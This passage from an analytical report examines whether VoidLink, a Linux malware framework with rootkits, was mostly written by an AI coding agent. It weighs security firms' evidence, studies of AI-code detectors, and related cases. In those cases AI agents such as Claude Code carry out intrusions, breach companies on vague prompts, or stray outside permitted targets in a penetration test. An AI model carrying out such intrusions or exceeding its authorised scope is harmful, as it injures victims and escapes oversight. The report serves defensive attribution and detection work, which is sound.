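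The report gives no similarity score, so "resembled" is the analysts' impression. They also don't name the model they used or say how much of the framework they rebuilt. Their captioned pictures show work on the first sprint and the source folders after the second sprint.

A comparison with human programmers would have made the test more informative. If a specification fixes the components, the messages they exchange and the criteria each must meet, anyone who follows it will write a broadly similar program. Check Point attributed the resemblance to detailed documents, which leave a model less room for interpretation. They would also leave a person less room, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of who wrote the original.

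Similarities that the specifications didn't require, such as the same unnecessary function or the same mistake, would be stronger evidence. Check Point doesn't report any. Their absence wouldn't prove much, because nobody knows which model the developer used, and another model might not produce the same unnecessary code or mistakes.

### Signs in the malware

Sysdig, Ontinue and Elastic Security Labs all found signs of AI in VoidLink's code, but they examined different material. Sysdig and Ontinue started from compiled programs, which contain machine instructions instead of the source code programmers write. Compiling normally removes programmers' comments but keeps any messages the program prints. One variant Sysdig examined unusually contained about 700 kilobytes of rootkit source code. Elastic had rootkit source code from its separate cache.

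Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80% but didn't explain how it arrived at that figure, which is best read as the analysts' level of confidence. It is the chance that AI helped at all, not the share of the code that AI wrote.

Sysdig noted that VoidLink's debug messages had the same format in every module. Ontinue found long, descriptive messages with formal words such as "successfully" and "initialized", and argued that professional malware developers keep logs short or cryptic and remove such messages before release. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) offers some support from ordinary programming. It compared human code with the output of three language models and found that the models' code was more prone to unused constructs and leftover debugging.

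An unfinished program would also contain debug messages. Ontinue called its sample a production binary, meaning one ready for use. But Check Point Research included the same file in the list of implants it published on 13 January, and described many of its samples at the time as builds in progress. Unit 42 found verbose debug logging in many samples of proof-of-concept and research code, which people write to demonstrate a technique. The leak suggests another possible explanation for the consistent format. If VoidLink's coding rules covered log messages, anyone who followed them would have written uniform ones.

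The implant's start-up messages label its steps as numbered phases, up to Phase 8. Ontinue found no Phase 7 and two different functions labelled Phase 5. Its researcher, Rhys Downing, thought this was consistent with a model having written the code in response to separate prompts, with nothing to coordinate the numbering between them.

That is plausible, but people make the same mistake when they delete one step, add another and forget to renumber the rest. The error is better evidence that somebody assembled or edited the code in pieces than that a machine wrote it. Sysdig noticed a similar mismatch in the rootkit, where two ways of sending it commands used different numbers for the same operations. Sysdig concluded that the two parts had evolved independently and did not count the mismatch as a sign of AI.

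Sysdig treated very consistent formatting as a sign of AI, while Ontinue treated inconsistent numbering as one. Both could be right, since they looked at different features. But if both consistency and inconsistency count as evidence of AI, an analyst who already suspects it will nearly always find support.

The rootkit files that Elastic Security Labs obtained contain a list of fixes in five phases, and labels throughout the code give the phase and number of each fix. Elastic considered this its most compelling evidence, because the list reads like a conversation in which a user asks for one kind of improvement after another. A careful programmer working through a list of faults might leave similar labels, but that would be a lot of bookkeeping for one person's unfinished malware, and a model does it without any extra work from the user.

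Sysdig also counted the uniform use of "v3" in component names as a sign of AI. Of the 35 plugins in Check Point's January appendix, 33 have "v3" in their names. The exceptions are a test that does nothing and a basic plugin that also has a "v3" version. This is weak evidence, because VoidLink's plugin interface was called version 3, and a human programmer might well label plugins with the version of the interface they fit.

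Sysdig also cited the name "John Doe" in response templates as a sign of AI, since models often use this name in examples, a habit they learned from people. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, explained in an interview, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), that malware authors were copying example code from the internet before they had language models, and that placeholder names are still a sign of copying. "John Doe" therefore suggests that the developer didn't write that passage from scratch, but it doesn't show where the passage came from.

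**Comments.** Elastic found comments that explained very simple operations, including one that only named what a three-line loop did. It argued that an experienced kernel programmer wouldn't write them. Every source file also separated its sections with the same decorative line, although the files were for different kernel versions. Other comments listed one approach after another, like a model's reasoning left in its output.

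Arctic Wolf, another security company, also lists tutorial-style comments and numbered task breakdowns as typical traces of language models in malware. A person could write either. A programmer still learning might explain simple steps, and one who is stuck might leave notes about failed attempts. Inexperience or difficulty is a weaker explanation for the combination, particularly the identical decoration in every file. Of the three companies' findings, Elastic's are the strongest evidence that a model wrote much of the code it examined, but they cover only the rootkits.

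The three assessments also aren't fully independent. Elastic's analysts wrote after Check Point had announced its conclusion, which they cited, so they knew what they were likely to find. Ontinue published nearly three weeks after that announcement. Only Sysdig made its assessment before the leak became public.

### How reliable are stylistic signs?

How well software can tell AI-written code from human code depends heavily on the test. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, 2026) describes a detector that uses simple features of style and structure. It scored 0.995 on a dataset of 600,000 samples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

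*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors performed much worse on unfamiliar code. The researchers assembled two million code samples from people and 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in three languages, then tested them on other kinds of code. The average score fell from 0.63 on familiar material to about 0.2 on research code and general-purpose software, which was worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that performance was "far below practical usability".

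VoidLink would be an unfamiliar case for most of these detectors because it is malware and its implant is written in Zig, which is not among the nine languages in that collection.

Orel and colleagues also looked for samples that every detector got wrong in the human-or-AI test, and found only human code labelled as AI. They checked these samples by hand, saw none of the usual signs of AI-written code, and concluded that the samples were unlike the human code the detectors were trained on. A rootkit developer's code might be unusual in the same way, and detectors might mislabel it too.

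Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the results most relevant to VoidLink in *From Tokens to Files*. They had one model turn a human-written file into a specification and another write a new file from the specification alone, which is close to what Check Point thinks happened with VoidLink. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of human files, their detector scored about 89 out of 100 on files written this way, including files by models that were new to it.

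The detector did far worse on mixed files. It scored 50 when a model had completed a file that a person had started, and 45 when a model had filled gaps in one. Labelling everything as human would have scored about 40 on the same files. Xu and colleagues concluded that recognising code with some AI involvement is a different problem from recognising code that AI wrote entirely.

Across all the kinds of files the researchers tested, the detector caught 47% of those with AI involvement, but only 21% after they removed the comments. Compiling a program also removes its comments, along with much else, so AI involvement is harder to detect in a compiled program. Kaye made the same point about malware and added that well-written, uniform log messages may survive, though not all code with such features comes from AI.

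It would be useful to run a detector of this kind on the VoidLink source code that Check Point and Elastic have, but neither company reports having done so. Check Point is especially well placed to do it because it also has the specifications. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) reports that human and AI code are hard to tell apart statistically without information about the task. Including that information makes it easier because the test can then isolate differences in style.

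All of these studies tested detection software on source code. None measured how often an experienced analyst correctly judges whether AI wrote a piece of malware, so we have no error rate for the judgements of Sysdig, Ontinue or Elastic. The developer doesn't seem to have tried to hide that AI was involved, which probably made the analysts' job easier. *Droid*, a 2025 study of detection methods, found most existing detectors "almost entirely unusable" on AI code deliberately made to look human.

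### Signs of human work

Sysdig and Elastic both concluded that a person was closely involved. Sysdig cited technically precise comments in natural Chinese, detailed knowledge of the kernel, practical experience of attacks and the deliberate choice of Zig. Elastic cited real server addresses in usage examples, rootkits compiled for particular kernel versions, and a script that connected the rootkits to a wider set of attack tools.

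The Chinese comments are poor evidence of a human author. Language models write fluent technical Chinese, and the instructions in TRAE's helper files were in Chinese too. Sysdig counted the comments in the rootkit code as a sign of human expertise, while Elastic thought their style suggested that a model wrote them. Both companies quote one of the same comments, so they were probably looking at versions of the same code. Sysdig also reproduced a comment that lists several numbered methods of doing one task, much like the notes that Elastic took for a model's reasoning.

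Kernel knowledge is also ambiguous evidence of who wrote the code, because a model can supply a lot of it. The choice of Zig may show that a person made a decision about the project, but it doesn't show who wrote the code.

Elastic's evidence is better, but it is mainly about use and testing. Somebody had servers, built the rootkits for real systems and fitted them into a larger operation, but that person needn't have written the code. Elastic described the ten versions of one small program as perhaps its most vivid evidence of AI, then cited them again as evidence of human debugging. Both can be true if a person tested each version and reported the errors, and a model wrote the next one, which is roughly how Elastic thought the work had gone.

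The signs of human involvement suggest that AI had considerable help building VoidLink, but they don't make it less likely that AI wrote nearly all the code.

### AI-assisted or almost entirely AI-written?

The evidence that VoidLink was AI-assisted is strong. The developer used a coding agent's environment for the project, and three companies found code that looked at least partly AI-written. The signs in the code are unlikely to all be misleading, even though each has an explanation that doesn't involve AI, given that the helper files were also on the developer's server.

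The claim that AI wrote most of the code depends less on the code's style than on the pace of the work, which was too fast for a person typing unless much of the code already existed. The code also matches the coding rules, which shows that it followed the AI's plan. Cisco Talos used a longer timetable of about two months, but still thought that a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in that time without an AI programming environment. It took that timetable from published reports, so its view doesn't independently confirm the dates.

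The evidence is weakest on how much code the developer had at the start, which isn't publicly known. If 30,000 of the 88,000 lines came from older work, the agent would have written at most about two-thirds of the code that week, which is most of it but well short of "almost entirely". The older code might also have come from a model.

Nobody has published an estimate of the AI's share based on the code itself, and current detectors couldn't produce a reliable one. When Xu and colleagues tried to identify individual AI-written lines in an outside collection of files that mixed human and AI code, their best method scored 0.589, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

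Code of mixed authorship is also easy to mistake for pure AI output. The best detector on the finer-grained test by Orel and colleagues labelled 58% of hybrid code as fully AI-generated and recognised only 39% as hybrid. These errors may be less serious than they sound, because many of the samples were human programs that a model had rewritten. But Check Point thinks the same thing happened to VoidLink's starting code, and it isn't obvious what "AI-written" should mean in such a case, since the model may have written every line while some of the ideas and structure came from a person.

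"Mostly AI-written" is a safer description than "almost entirely AI-written", because the published files can't rule out some older code or some rewriting by hand.

### Was AI's part invisible before the leak?

Sysdig's early assessment is the main evidence against the statement in Check Point's March digest that AI's involvement was "invisible" before the leak. Sysdig had some source code, from a variant that contained it, but all four of its signs of AI were in messages, names and templates, which can survive in a compiled program. Check Point had samples of the same malware, so it could presumably have noticed these signs too. Its first report didn't mention AI and took VoidLink's polish as a sign of skilled developers.

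ReliaQuest, a security company that publishes a guide to recognising AI-generated material, notes that analysts once took neat, heavily commented code as a sign of a careful or skilled attacker, but that such code may now equally be a sign of AI. An analyst's conclusion may therefore depend on which explanation they think of first.

Sysdig was right to suspect AI, but it left a 20–30% chance that AI hadn't helped at all, and it thought AI had mainly produced the repetitive parts. One correct assessment also can't show how often the same signs would lead Sysdig to suspect AI wrongly. So before the leak, an outsider could have good reason to suspect that AI had helped, but little chance of discovering that it had written the plan and probably most of the program.

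The digest also makes a more modest claim, that AI's role "is not always obvious from the final product". VoidLink and the research on detectors both support this well. Check Point's advice to assume AI involvement by default is harder to assess. It may keep analysts from repeating Check Point's mistake of attributing a large program to a large team. But an analyst who starts from that assumption can easily read ordinary debug messages as confirmation, and any count of AI-written malware made this way would be unreliable.

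## Did one person start the project in November 2025?

One person may well have directed the work recorded in the leaked files, but VoidLink is probably older than November 2025. On 10 February 2026, Cisco Talos published a report on a group that had been using VoidLink, with victims going back to September 2025. If those dates are right, the developer spent the last week of November rebuilding an existing tool. The report contains much less about how many people wrote VoidLink.

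### The September victims

Check Point Research says development "likely began" in late November 2025, when the developer turned to the AI coding agent TRAE SOLO. This estimate covers only the developer's work with the AI. The earliest leaked document doesn't rule out earlier work, which may have been on another machine or in a folder that wasn't exposed.

Cisco Talos found a group it calls UAT-9921 and knows of several victims connected with VoidLink between September 2025 and January 2026. Talos wrote that this "does not necessarily contradict" Check Point's account, because the leaked documents give dates for version 2.0, and Talos judges that the earlier activity still involved version 1.0.

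This would reconcile the dates, but Talos offers little to support it. In its text, Talos doesn't describe version 1.0, explain how its analysts recognised it or say how they dated the infections. The text of Check Point's report never mentions a version 2.0, so Talos may have taken the number from a picture of the planning documents.

Talos's phrase "VoidLink-related victims" is also imprecise. If intruders broke into a company in September and installed VoidLink there in December, an investigator might reasonably date that victim to September. Talos probably meant something more specific, since it assigned a version number to the early activity, but readers can't check this.

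Check Point has neither confirmed nor denied the earlier dates. Pedro Drimel Neto, who leads its malware analysis, told The Hacker News (2026) that the company had seen no evidence of VoidLink in use in September and could not verify activity outside its own data. A security company sees its own customers' machines and whatever people upload or leave exposed, so finding no victims in its data is poor evidence against another company's sighting.

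### What would an earlier version change?

Check Point makes two claims about the week, that the build was fast and that it started from nothing. Talos's findings don't affect the claim about speed, since 88,000 lines is still a lot of code for one week.

The claim that the project started from nothing is harder to defend. Somebody who had already used an earlier version on real machines would know which features worked and which were missing, and would have a design to give the agent. Working these things out takes a large part of the time in any software project, so a week of development is much less remarkable if they were already settled.

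Check Point Research itself found a sign of earlier work, a "minimal codebase" that the developer apparently gave the agent and the agent later rewrote. This codebase may have been version 1.0, though neither company says it was. A program that ran on several victims' machines must have contained working code, but it could still have been small.

If the agent rewrote everything, AI could have written nearly all of the code in December even though the project was months old. A model may also have helped with version 1.0, but nobody has published anything about how the developer made that version.

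The version labels in the malware don't show whether one person started the project in November 2025. Sven Rath said on Cybersecurity Today that the first sample contained text identifying it as version 3 of the implant's core. Check Point says its investigation began with a copy uploaded by 4 December. If the November plan was for version 2.0, the core was already labelled version 3 about a week later.

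Perhaps the core and the whole framework had separate version numbers, as parts of ordinary software often do. The rootkits had their own, which went up to 5. The numbers may also mean very little, because a language model asked to improve a file will readily label the result v3. One plugin in Check Point Research's January list appears both with and without "v3" in its name. This suggests that the plugin system had an earlier version, though with a coding agent that version might have been only a day older.

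Elastic Security Labs found at least four generations of the rootkits in its cache but gave no dates for them. The earliest was written for CentOS 7, an old version of Linux. That doesn't show when the code was written, because companies still run old systems and attackers still write malware for them.

A sample from September would be the most useful evidence. Analysts could check it for signs of AI-generated code and compare it with the December source code to see how much of the earlier code remained. Neither Talos nor Check Point appears to have published such a comparison.

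### How many developers?

Check Point's argument for a single developer mostly weakens the evidence for several. Its analysts concluded that a language model had written the plan, so the three teams in it are not a good reason to believe in several developers, but that doesn't show there was only one.

There is little direct evidence that one person worked alone. TRAE's helper files preserve one set of opening instructions, apparently from one user, but others could have joined the project later. The speed of the work is also weak evidence, since two people with coding agents could have been just as fast.

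Other companies' wording does little to show whether one person started the project. Sysdig's analysis, published before the leak became public, gives little independent support for a single author. Sysdig thought the most likely author was "a skilled Chinese-speaking developer", but it also wrote of "developers" and "malware authors", and none of the evidence it listed bears on the number of people. Elastic Security Labs repeated Check Point's conclusion about a single developer, then used the plural when describing its own findings. Eli Smadja's phrase in The Hacker News, "what appears to be a single actor", is ambiguous because security researchers also call groups actors, though Check Point's own report does specify an individual.

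Better evidence may exist. Version-control systems normally record who made each change, and many of the early samples contained debug symbols, which can include the programmer's username. Edit times might also show whether people worked in shifts. Check Point's reports mention none of this evidence, although its analysts had the files and may have looked for it.

Cisco Talos wrote that development "seems to be split into teams", which at first seems to conflict with Check Point's account of how many people were involved. Talos gave no evidence for this, and its most likely source is the development plan, which Check Point had attributed to AI three weeks earlier. Talos's analysts knew about the planning documents, since they cited the planning done in the AI programming environment as one reason to think UAT-9921 knows Chinese. They also listed the same three programming languages that the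 plan assigned to the three teams.

Talos may have had other, unpublished information, but without it, Talos's remark is not evidence of human teams. The Hacker News reported the remark as a belief that development was "split across teams", and didn't mention that the only known teams came from an AI-written plan.

One developer is still the most plausible explanation for the November files. There is no public evidence of how many people worked on version 1.0.

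### Did the developer also carry out the attacks?

Talos uses the name UAT-9921 for whoever carried out the intrusions, but they may not have written the malware. Talos believes, with medium confidence, that the group has been active since at least 2019, though not necessarily with VoidLink. The developer could belong to an older group like this or supply it from outside. UAT-9921 could also be one person, although Talos refers to "operators".

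Talos found evidence of a close connection between VoidLink's operators and its development. The operators had source code for its kernel modules, the parts of its rootkits that run inside the Linux kernel, and tools for communicating with implants without going through the command-and-control server. Talos concluded that the operators had inside knowledge of how the implants communicate, but said it was unclear how separate development and operations were.

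This evidence may be weaker than it looks. One VoidLink variant that Sysdig examined carried the rootkit's source code so that it could build the rootkit on the infected machine. Sysdig also found that the malware contained a complete script for controlling the rootkit directly. If these were the source code and tools that Talos saw, anyone with a copy of VoidLink could have had them. The developer had also left source code in an open directory, where others could have found it before or after Check Point did.

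Talos doesn't describe the operators' tools in enough detail to tell whether they were the same. The operators probably got VoidLink from the developer, directly or through somebody else, because no public sale or release of it is known. If they were already using it in September, they can't have taken it from the files exposed in December.

### What did the attackers do with it?

Cisco Talos was highly confident that the operators had broken into servers either with login details they already had or by exploiting a flaw in Java-based software. It also saw signs that they had used malicious documents, but obtained no samples. Once inside, they installed VoidLink's implant. They also set up VoidLink command-and-control servers on compromised machines and used them to scan for more targets inside and outside the victim's network.

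Most of the known victims were technology companies, and some were in financial services. Talos doubted the operators had chosen these sectors deliberately, because they scanned whole blocks of 256 neighbouring IP addresses. Talos didn't say how many victims there were, which countries they were in, or what the operators took from them.

The operators don't seem to have used AI tools to break in or afterwards, so AI's only known role in the case was in development. Talos suggested that a future framework might have an AI agent prepare new tools during an attack, since VoidLink could already build plugins on demand.

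Check Point had seen no infections when it published its first report on 13 January, and a Check Point Research bulletin on 19 January still reported no confirmed infections. According to Talos, UAT-9921 was using VoidLink that month. Both accounts can be true, since Check Point was describing what it had seen. But Talos's account contradicts the companion post of 20 January, which ruled out any victims.

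Check Point Research doesn't seem to have revised its account since. In its March digest, it called VoidLink "deployment-ready", kept the late-November start date and mentioned neither UAT-9921 nor the September victims.

Elastic Security Labs' files are good evidence that somebody ran VoidLink's rootkits on real machines, but they don't show that the machines belonged to victims. Elastic wrote that somebody had tested the rootkits on "real targets", partly because the usage examples in a control script contained two real server addresses. But the script normally takes the address of the machine running the rootkit, and one of the two is also the address from which Sysdig's sample downloaded its next component. That supposed target may therefore have been the developer's own server, used for testing.

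### Could it have been a red-team exercise?

Cisco Talos could not rule out that UAT-9921's activity was red teaming, in which security specialists imitate attackers with the permission of the organisation they are testing. Talos considered this possible because VoidLink, which it described as "defense contractor grade", records every action and gives each user one of three roles (SuperAdmin, Operator or Viewer). Talos rarely sees such features in similar frameworks, and considers them essential when an operation needs legal and corporate oversight.

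User roles and activity logs are also standard in business software. A language model that planned VoidLink as if three corporate teams would build it might well have added both without being asked. The features are therefore only weak evidence of a lawful purpose, and they may not have existed in the version that Talos thinks the operators were using in September.

The scanning is slight evidence against a red team, because authorised testers normally work from an agreed list of targets. But Talos doesn't say who owned the scanned addresses. The number of victims and the mix of sectors don't help determine whether this was a red team either, because a testing company would have several clients.

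If the intrusions were exercises, the victims were clients who had agreed to them, and there would be no known criminal use of VoidLink. The September date would still be evidence against a November start, because even an authorised test requires a working program.

Cisco later dropped this caveat. In a post that also promotes one of its security products, it wrote that an advanced group had used VoidLink in "real campaigns" and did not mention red teams. The subtitle says that AI built the framework "in under a week", but the post doesn't explain how that fits with victims from September.

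### Has anything emerged since?

Talos's findings have had little independent confirmation. In May 2026, Malpedia's *UAT-9921*, an entry in a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, listed only two reports on the group. One was Talos's, and the other, published a day later, came from Isovalent, which Cisco owns.

The entry also goes further than Talos did. It lists critical infrastructure and internet-connected devices among VoidLink's targets, whereas Talos had only remarked that both depend heavily on Linux. It calls UAT-9921 a "China-nexus" group, which implies a link to China, but Talos had inferred only that the group's members know Chinese.

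Nobody appears to have named the developer publicly, and no arrests or more recent victims have been reported. There is one sign of another version besides the Rust successor that Rath announced in October. Talos found "clear indications" that somebody had compiled the main implant for Windows, but it couldn't obtain a sample.

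## How much did expertise matter, and how does VoidLink compare with other AI-assisted attacks?

Investigators disagree about how much skill it took to build VoidLink. Check Point Research and Sysdig describe a capable developer who used AI to work faster. Ontinue and Elastic Security Labs emphasise that AI lets less skilled people build malware like this. The companies disagree less than it seems, because they are partly talking about different skills. All four also have to infer the developer's skill from the work.

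### A skilled developer or a lower barrier?

In March, Check Point Research argued that the developer's combination of "deep security knowledge" and a disciplined way of working set VoidLink apart. It didn't list its evidence for the knowledge. Much of that evidence presumably came from the quality of the malware, which is an ambiguous sign of expertise now that a model can supply some of what an expert knows.

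Sysdig thought some practical features came from real experience of attacks, such as downloads that resume after an interruption and fallbacks for when something fails. Somebody who had lost a connection halfway through an operation might well think of these, but a language model might too, since both are common in ordinary software.

Sysdig also noted that most of VoidLink's individual techniques were already well documented, and that the professional part was how VoidLink combined them. Because models are good at reproducing documented techniques, what was new is a better test of the developer's skill. Sysdig knew of no earlier malware that supplied each machine with a suitable rootkit in the way VoidLink did, but no published file shows whether that idea came from the developer, the agent or somebody else's design.

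Ontinue took the debug messages left in the program as a sign that its developer relied heavily on an agent, and concluded that such malware had become easier to build. But a developer who didn't tidy the code may still have been able to write it themselves.

Elastic thought that operators with "moderate Linux knowledge" could now produce rootkits that once required years of kernel programming experience. By this it meant people who understand the concepts but couldn't write the code from scratch. VoidLink's files contain repeated attempts at small programs, which fits that description, though kernel code is difficult enough that an expert might have needed several attempts too.

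Even by Elastic's account, a person set the requirements and tested the results on real systems. AI could have done most of the kernel programming, but the developer still had to decide what the framework should do and recognise when a rootkit wasn't working. Those tasks take more than a beginner's skill, but they don't require "deep security knowledge" in every area, and this developer did leave the project's own files on an open server.

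How much AI reduced the skill needed to build malware like VoidLink remains in dispute. The obvious test would be to give novices the same tools and see what they built, but nobody has reported doing this. Check Point's reproduction doesn't settle the question, because professional malware analysts directed the agent and worked from finished specifications.

### Does AI help novices to attack?

The most relevant trial took place between September 2025 and January 2026, while VoidLink was in development. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking exercises and let half of them use AI. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the work, which was done for RAND, a research institute.

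AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an entire attack. On the easiest exercise, completion rates were higher with AI than without it, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically trained participants. But most of the effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises with or without AI. AI helped novices most at the start, which the researchers called "onboarding".

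The result didn't last long. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

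The later study used newer models, and its agent did the work itself instead of advising a person through a chat window. VoidLink's developer had an agent but only 2025 models, a combination neither study tested. The exercises also involved breaking into machines that nobody was defending, which is a different task from building a malware framework.

Other results suggest that experts gain more than beginners. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams were much more productive with agents, but less skilled teams did worse with them. The organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people still need skills. Teams that chose to use agents may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

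In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison with 40 people, matched in pairs mainly by their experience of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network). Each spent eight hours on an identical network. Those with an AI agent found more valid weaknesses and reached more of the machines, although the highest scorer worked without AI. Participants with AI also strayed outside the permitted targets more often. Working alone, the agent failed to get into any of the internal machines.

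That is good evidence that people still mattered in November 2026, at least with the model in that study, though a stronger model might have done more without help. Findings in this area go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten that trend.

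So the studies support the idea that the barrier fell during 2026, but they provide much less evidence that a novice could have built VoidLink in November 2025.

### Method and skill

Check Point attributes VoidLink to its developer's method as well as expertise. In January and February 2026, Check Point Research followed discussions on crime forums and found that most people there used AI without any structure, asking a model for malware much as they would type a query into a search engine. VoidLink's developer, by contrast, first asked for a plan and coding rules.

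This contrast is plausible, but Check Point gave no count of the posts it examined. It also acknowledged that more capable people leave fewer traces on open forums, so a survey of those forums will mostly find beginners. Because VoidLink's developer apparently had both a method and some expertise, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of AI session logs and configuration files that attackers had left behind. Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. One person who understood little about programming obtained a working tool for flooding websites with traffic, but had great trouble improving it. That person also seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use with the tool. More skilled people built what Talos considered highly effective platforms.

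Talos judged people's skill partly from the same logs that recorded their results, so anyone who got poor results was likely to look unskilled. Still, one of its cases is a useful comparison with VoidLink. An operator whom Talos took to be a French speaker and rated a novice-to-intermediate programmer had written the agent a detailed instruction file, with coding conventions and a fixed output format.

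The result was a large tool for stealing passwords and keys, with duplicated code, unreliable checks and features that didn't work as advertised. In this case, at least, structured instructions didn't make up for inexperience. Still, the tool seems to have collected data from 54 targets.

### Other malware built with AI

According to Check Point Research, most of the solid evidence of AI-written malware before VoidLink involved inexperienced authors or programs that largely copied open-source tools. It cited FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024, as an example of inexperienced authors. FunkSec shows that people could already get some kind of malware out of a model without much skill, and VoidLink was new because it was advanced.

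Several later cases involve coding agents or assistants. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency fraud whose operator used AI throughout its development, including to fix faulty builds and prepare malware for distribution. Rapid7 learned this from a web directory the operator had left exposed, much as Check Point had with VoidLink. The malware was one part of a larger business that also included lists of phone numbers, phishing pages and fake wallet applications.

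By late 2026, the use of a coding agent no longer made VoidLink unusual, but the range of what the agent built still did. No other published case includes a comparable combination of rootkits, plugins, server and dashboard, or planning documents that show so clearly how the work was organised. However, researchers learned about most of these cases because somebody was careless with their files. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* quotes Check Point's analysts wondering how many other sophisticated frameworks AI had built without leaving such traces. The number is unknown, and a more careful developer could have built something better than VoidLink without anyone realising that AI was involved.

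### AI that carries out the attack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign. According to a Security Boulevard article, AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. The article calls this "a similar situation" to VoidLink, but in that campaign AI ran the intrusions. With VoidLink, AI wrote the software, and people apparently carried out the intrusions that Cisco Talos attributes to UAT-9921.

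Anthropic concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had fallen substantially. Its case involved a state group, which could presumably find skilled people without AI, so the case is weaker evidence for that conclusion than for the claim that AI reduces the labour an attack requires.

A case from June 2026 is much stronger evidence about how much skill an attacker needs. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had used. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and the agent worked out which services were exposed, looked for weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that the attacker remained a beginner in other respects and left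 serious gaps in the operation.

If a beginner could breach 14 companies this way, expertise is probably not always essential. But building a framework is a different job from breaking in, because many components have to keep working together on machines the developer has never seen. An intruder only has to exploit one weakness once, and can move on to another company if that fails.

Agents may also make large frameworks less necessary. The security company Trend Micro obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking attacker who used an AI agent over about a month in spring 2026. The agent moved a command-and-control server and ran a small botnet, a group of compromised computers under one person's control. The whole control operation fitted into three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes, whereas VoidLink had 88,000 lines of code within a week.

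The two did very different amounts of work, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, much of VoidLink's polish, such as its menus and dashboard, is there for human operators' convenience. An attacker who can instruct an agent in plain language has less need for these features. Agents can also work quickly. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes how one financially motivated attacker did this with a group of agents.

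### Malware that consults a model

Some malware uses AI after reaching the victim's computer. On 31 October 2026, Cisco Talos described VOLTA, a program that steals passwords and other personal data from Windows computers. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* that VOLTA sends the stolen data to a commercial language model, which ranks the victim's assets by how easily a criminal could turn them into money. VOLTA also prompts the model to assess the victim's security habits.

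Whether malware consults a model while running has little to do with who wrote it. A person could write VOLTA by hand, and the published summaries don't say whether AI helped. AI wrote most of VoidLink, by contrast, but no published analysis reports that it consults a model. VoidLink can change its behaviour when it finds security products, but it follows fixed rules to do so.

VOLTA depends on outside companies' models, so those companies may be able to notice and block its requests. But it communicates only with third-party services, so investigators have no attacker-owned server to examine or shut down. Check Point learned how VoidLink's developer had worked because there was such a server.

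VOLTA's author also seems to have built it for sale. Each copy has blank settings for a customer's details, which led Talos's researcher to think the author sells access and generates a custom program for each buyer. Buyers would need very little skill, but criminals were selling ready-made malware long before language models.

Other recent malware besides VOLTA has a built-in use for AI. UT Austin RSOC's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* describes Dolphin X, whose seller advertises an AI feature that profiles victims and assigns each a risk score. In October, Cisco Talos announced that it had seen attackers using NIK C2, a command-and-control framework with AI built in. As a command-and-control framework, NIK C2 is closer to VoidLink in purpose than VOLTA is, but Talos did not say in its announcement that AI wrote it.

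### What can analysts infer from good malware?

Analysts have often treated well-made malware as a sign of a well-funded author, as Check Point did in its first report on VoidLink. This sign was never perfect, because gifted individuals can write good software without much funding and rich organisations sometimes write poor software. Coding agents have made it less reliable.

Check Point Research advises assuming AI involvement by default. The summary of its March digest contains a milder version of this advice, which is only to consider AI a possibility from the outset. This is sensible and has no downside.

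The default assumption that a malware author had some help from AI may well be right most of the time, now that so many programmers use it. But it isn't very informative, because an analyst who wants to estimate the author's resources needs to know how much of the work AI did.

Polished malware can still come from state groups, which also have agents, as Anthropic's report shows. Its quality is now weaker evidence of whether one person or a well-resourced group made it, so analysts have to rely more on other signs of resources, such as how long an operation has run, how many servers its operators pay for and what access they already had. The use of previously unknown software flaws used to be another good sign, but Cisco Talos found skilled people using AI to discover them in quantity.

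Style is also becoming less useful for linking programs to each other. If two pieces of malware have the same unusual comments or layout, they may have the same author, or their authors may have used the same model. The matching Chinese comments that helped Elastic Security Labs attribute its cache would now be weak evidence on their own. The server address found in both Elastic's files and Sysdig's sample is much stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to give two unrelated users the same working server address.

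### Detecting malware whoever wrote it

Defenders can often catch malware without answering any of these questions. Sysdig found that VoidLink could be detected by its behaviour, even though it is built to avoid security products. Runtime monitoring, which watches what programs do on a machine, can pick up the unusual way VoidLink starts and installs its rootkits. It would also pick up the same behaviour in a program written by hand.

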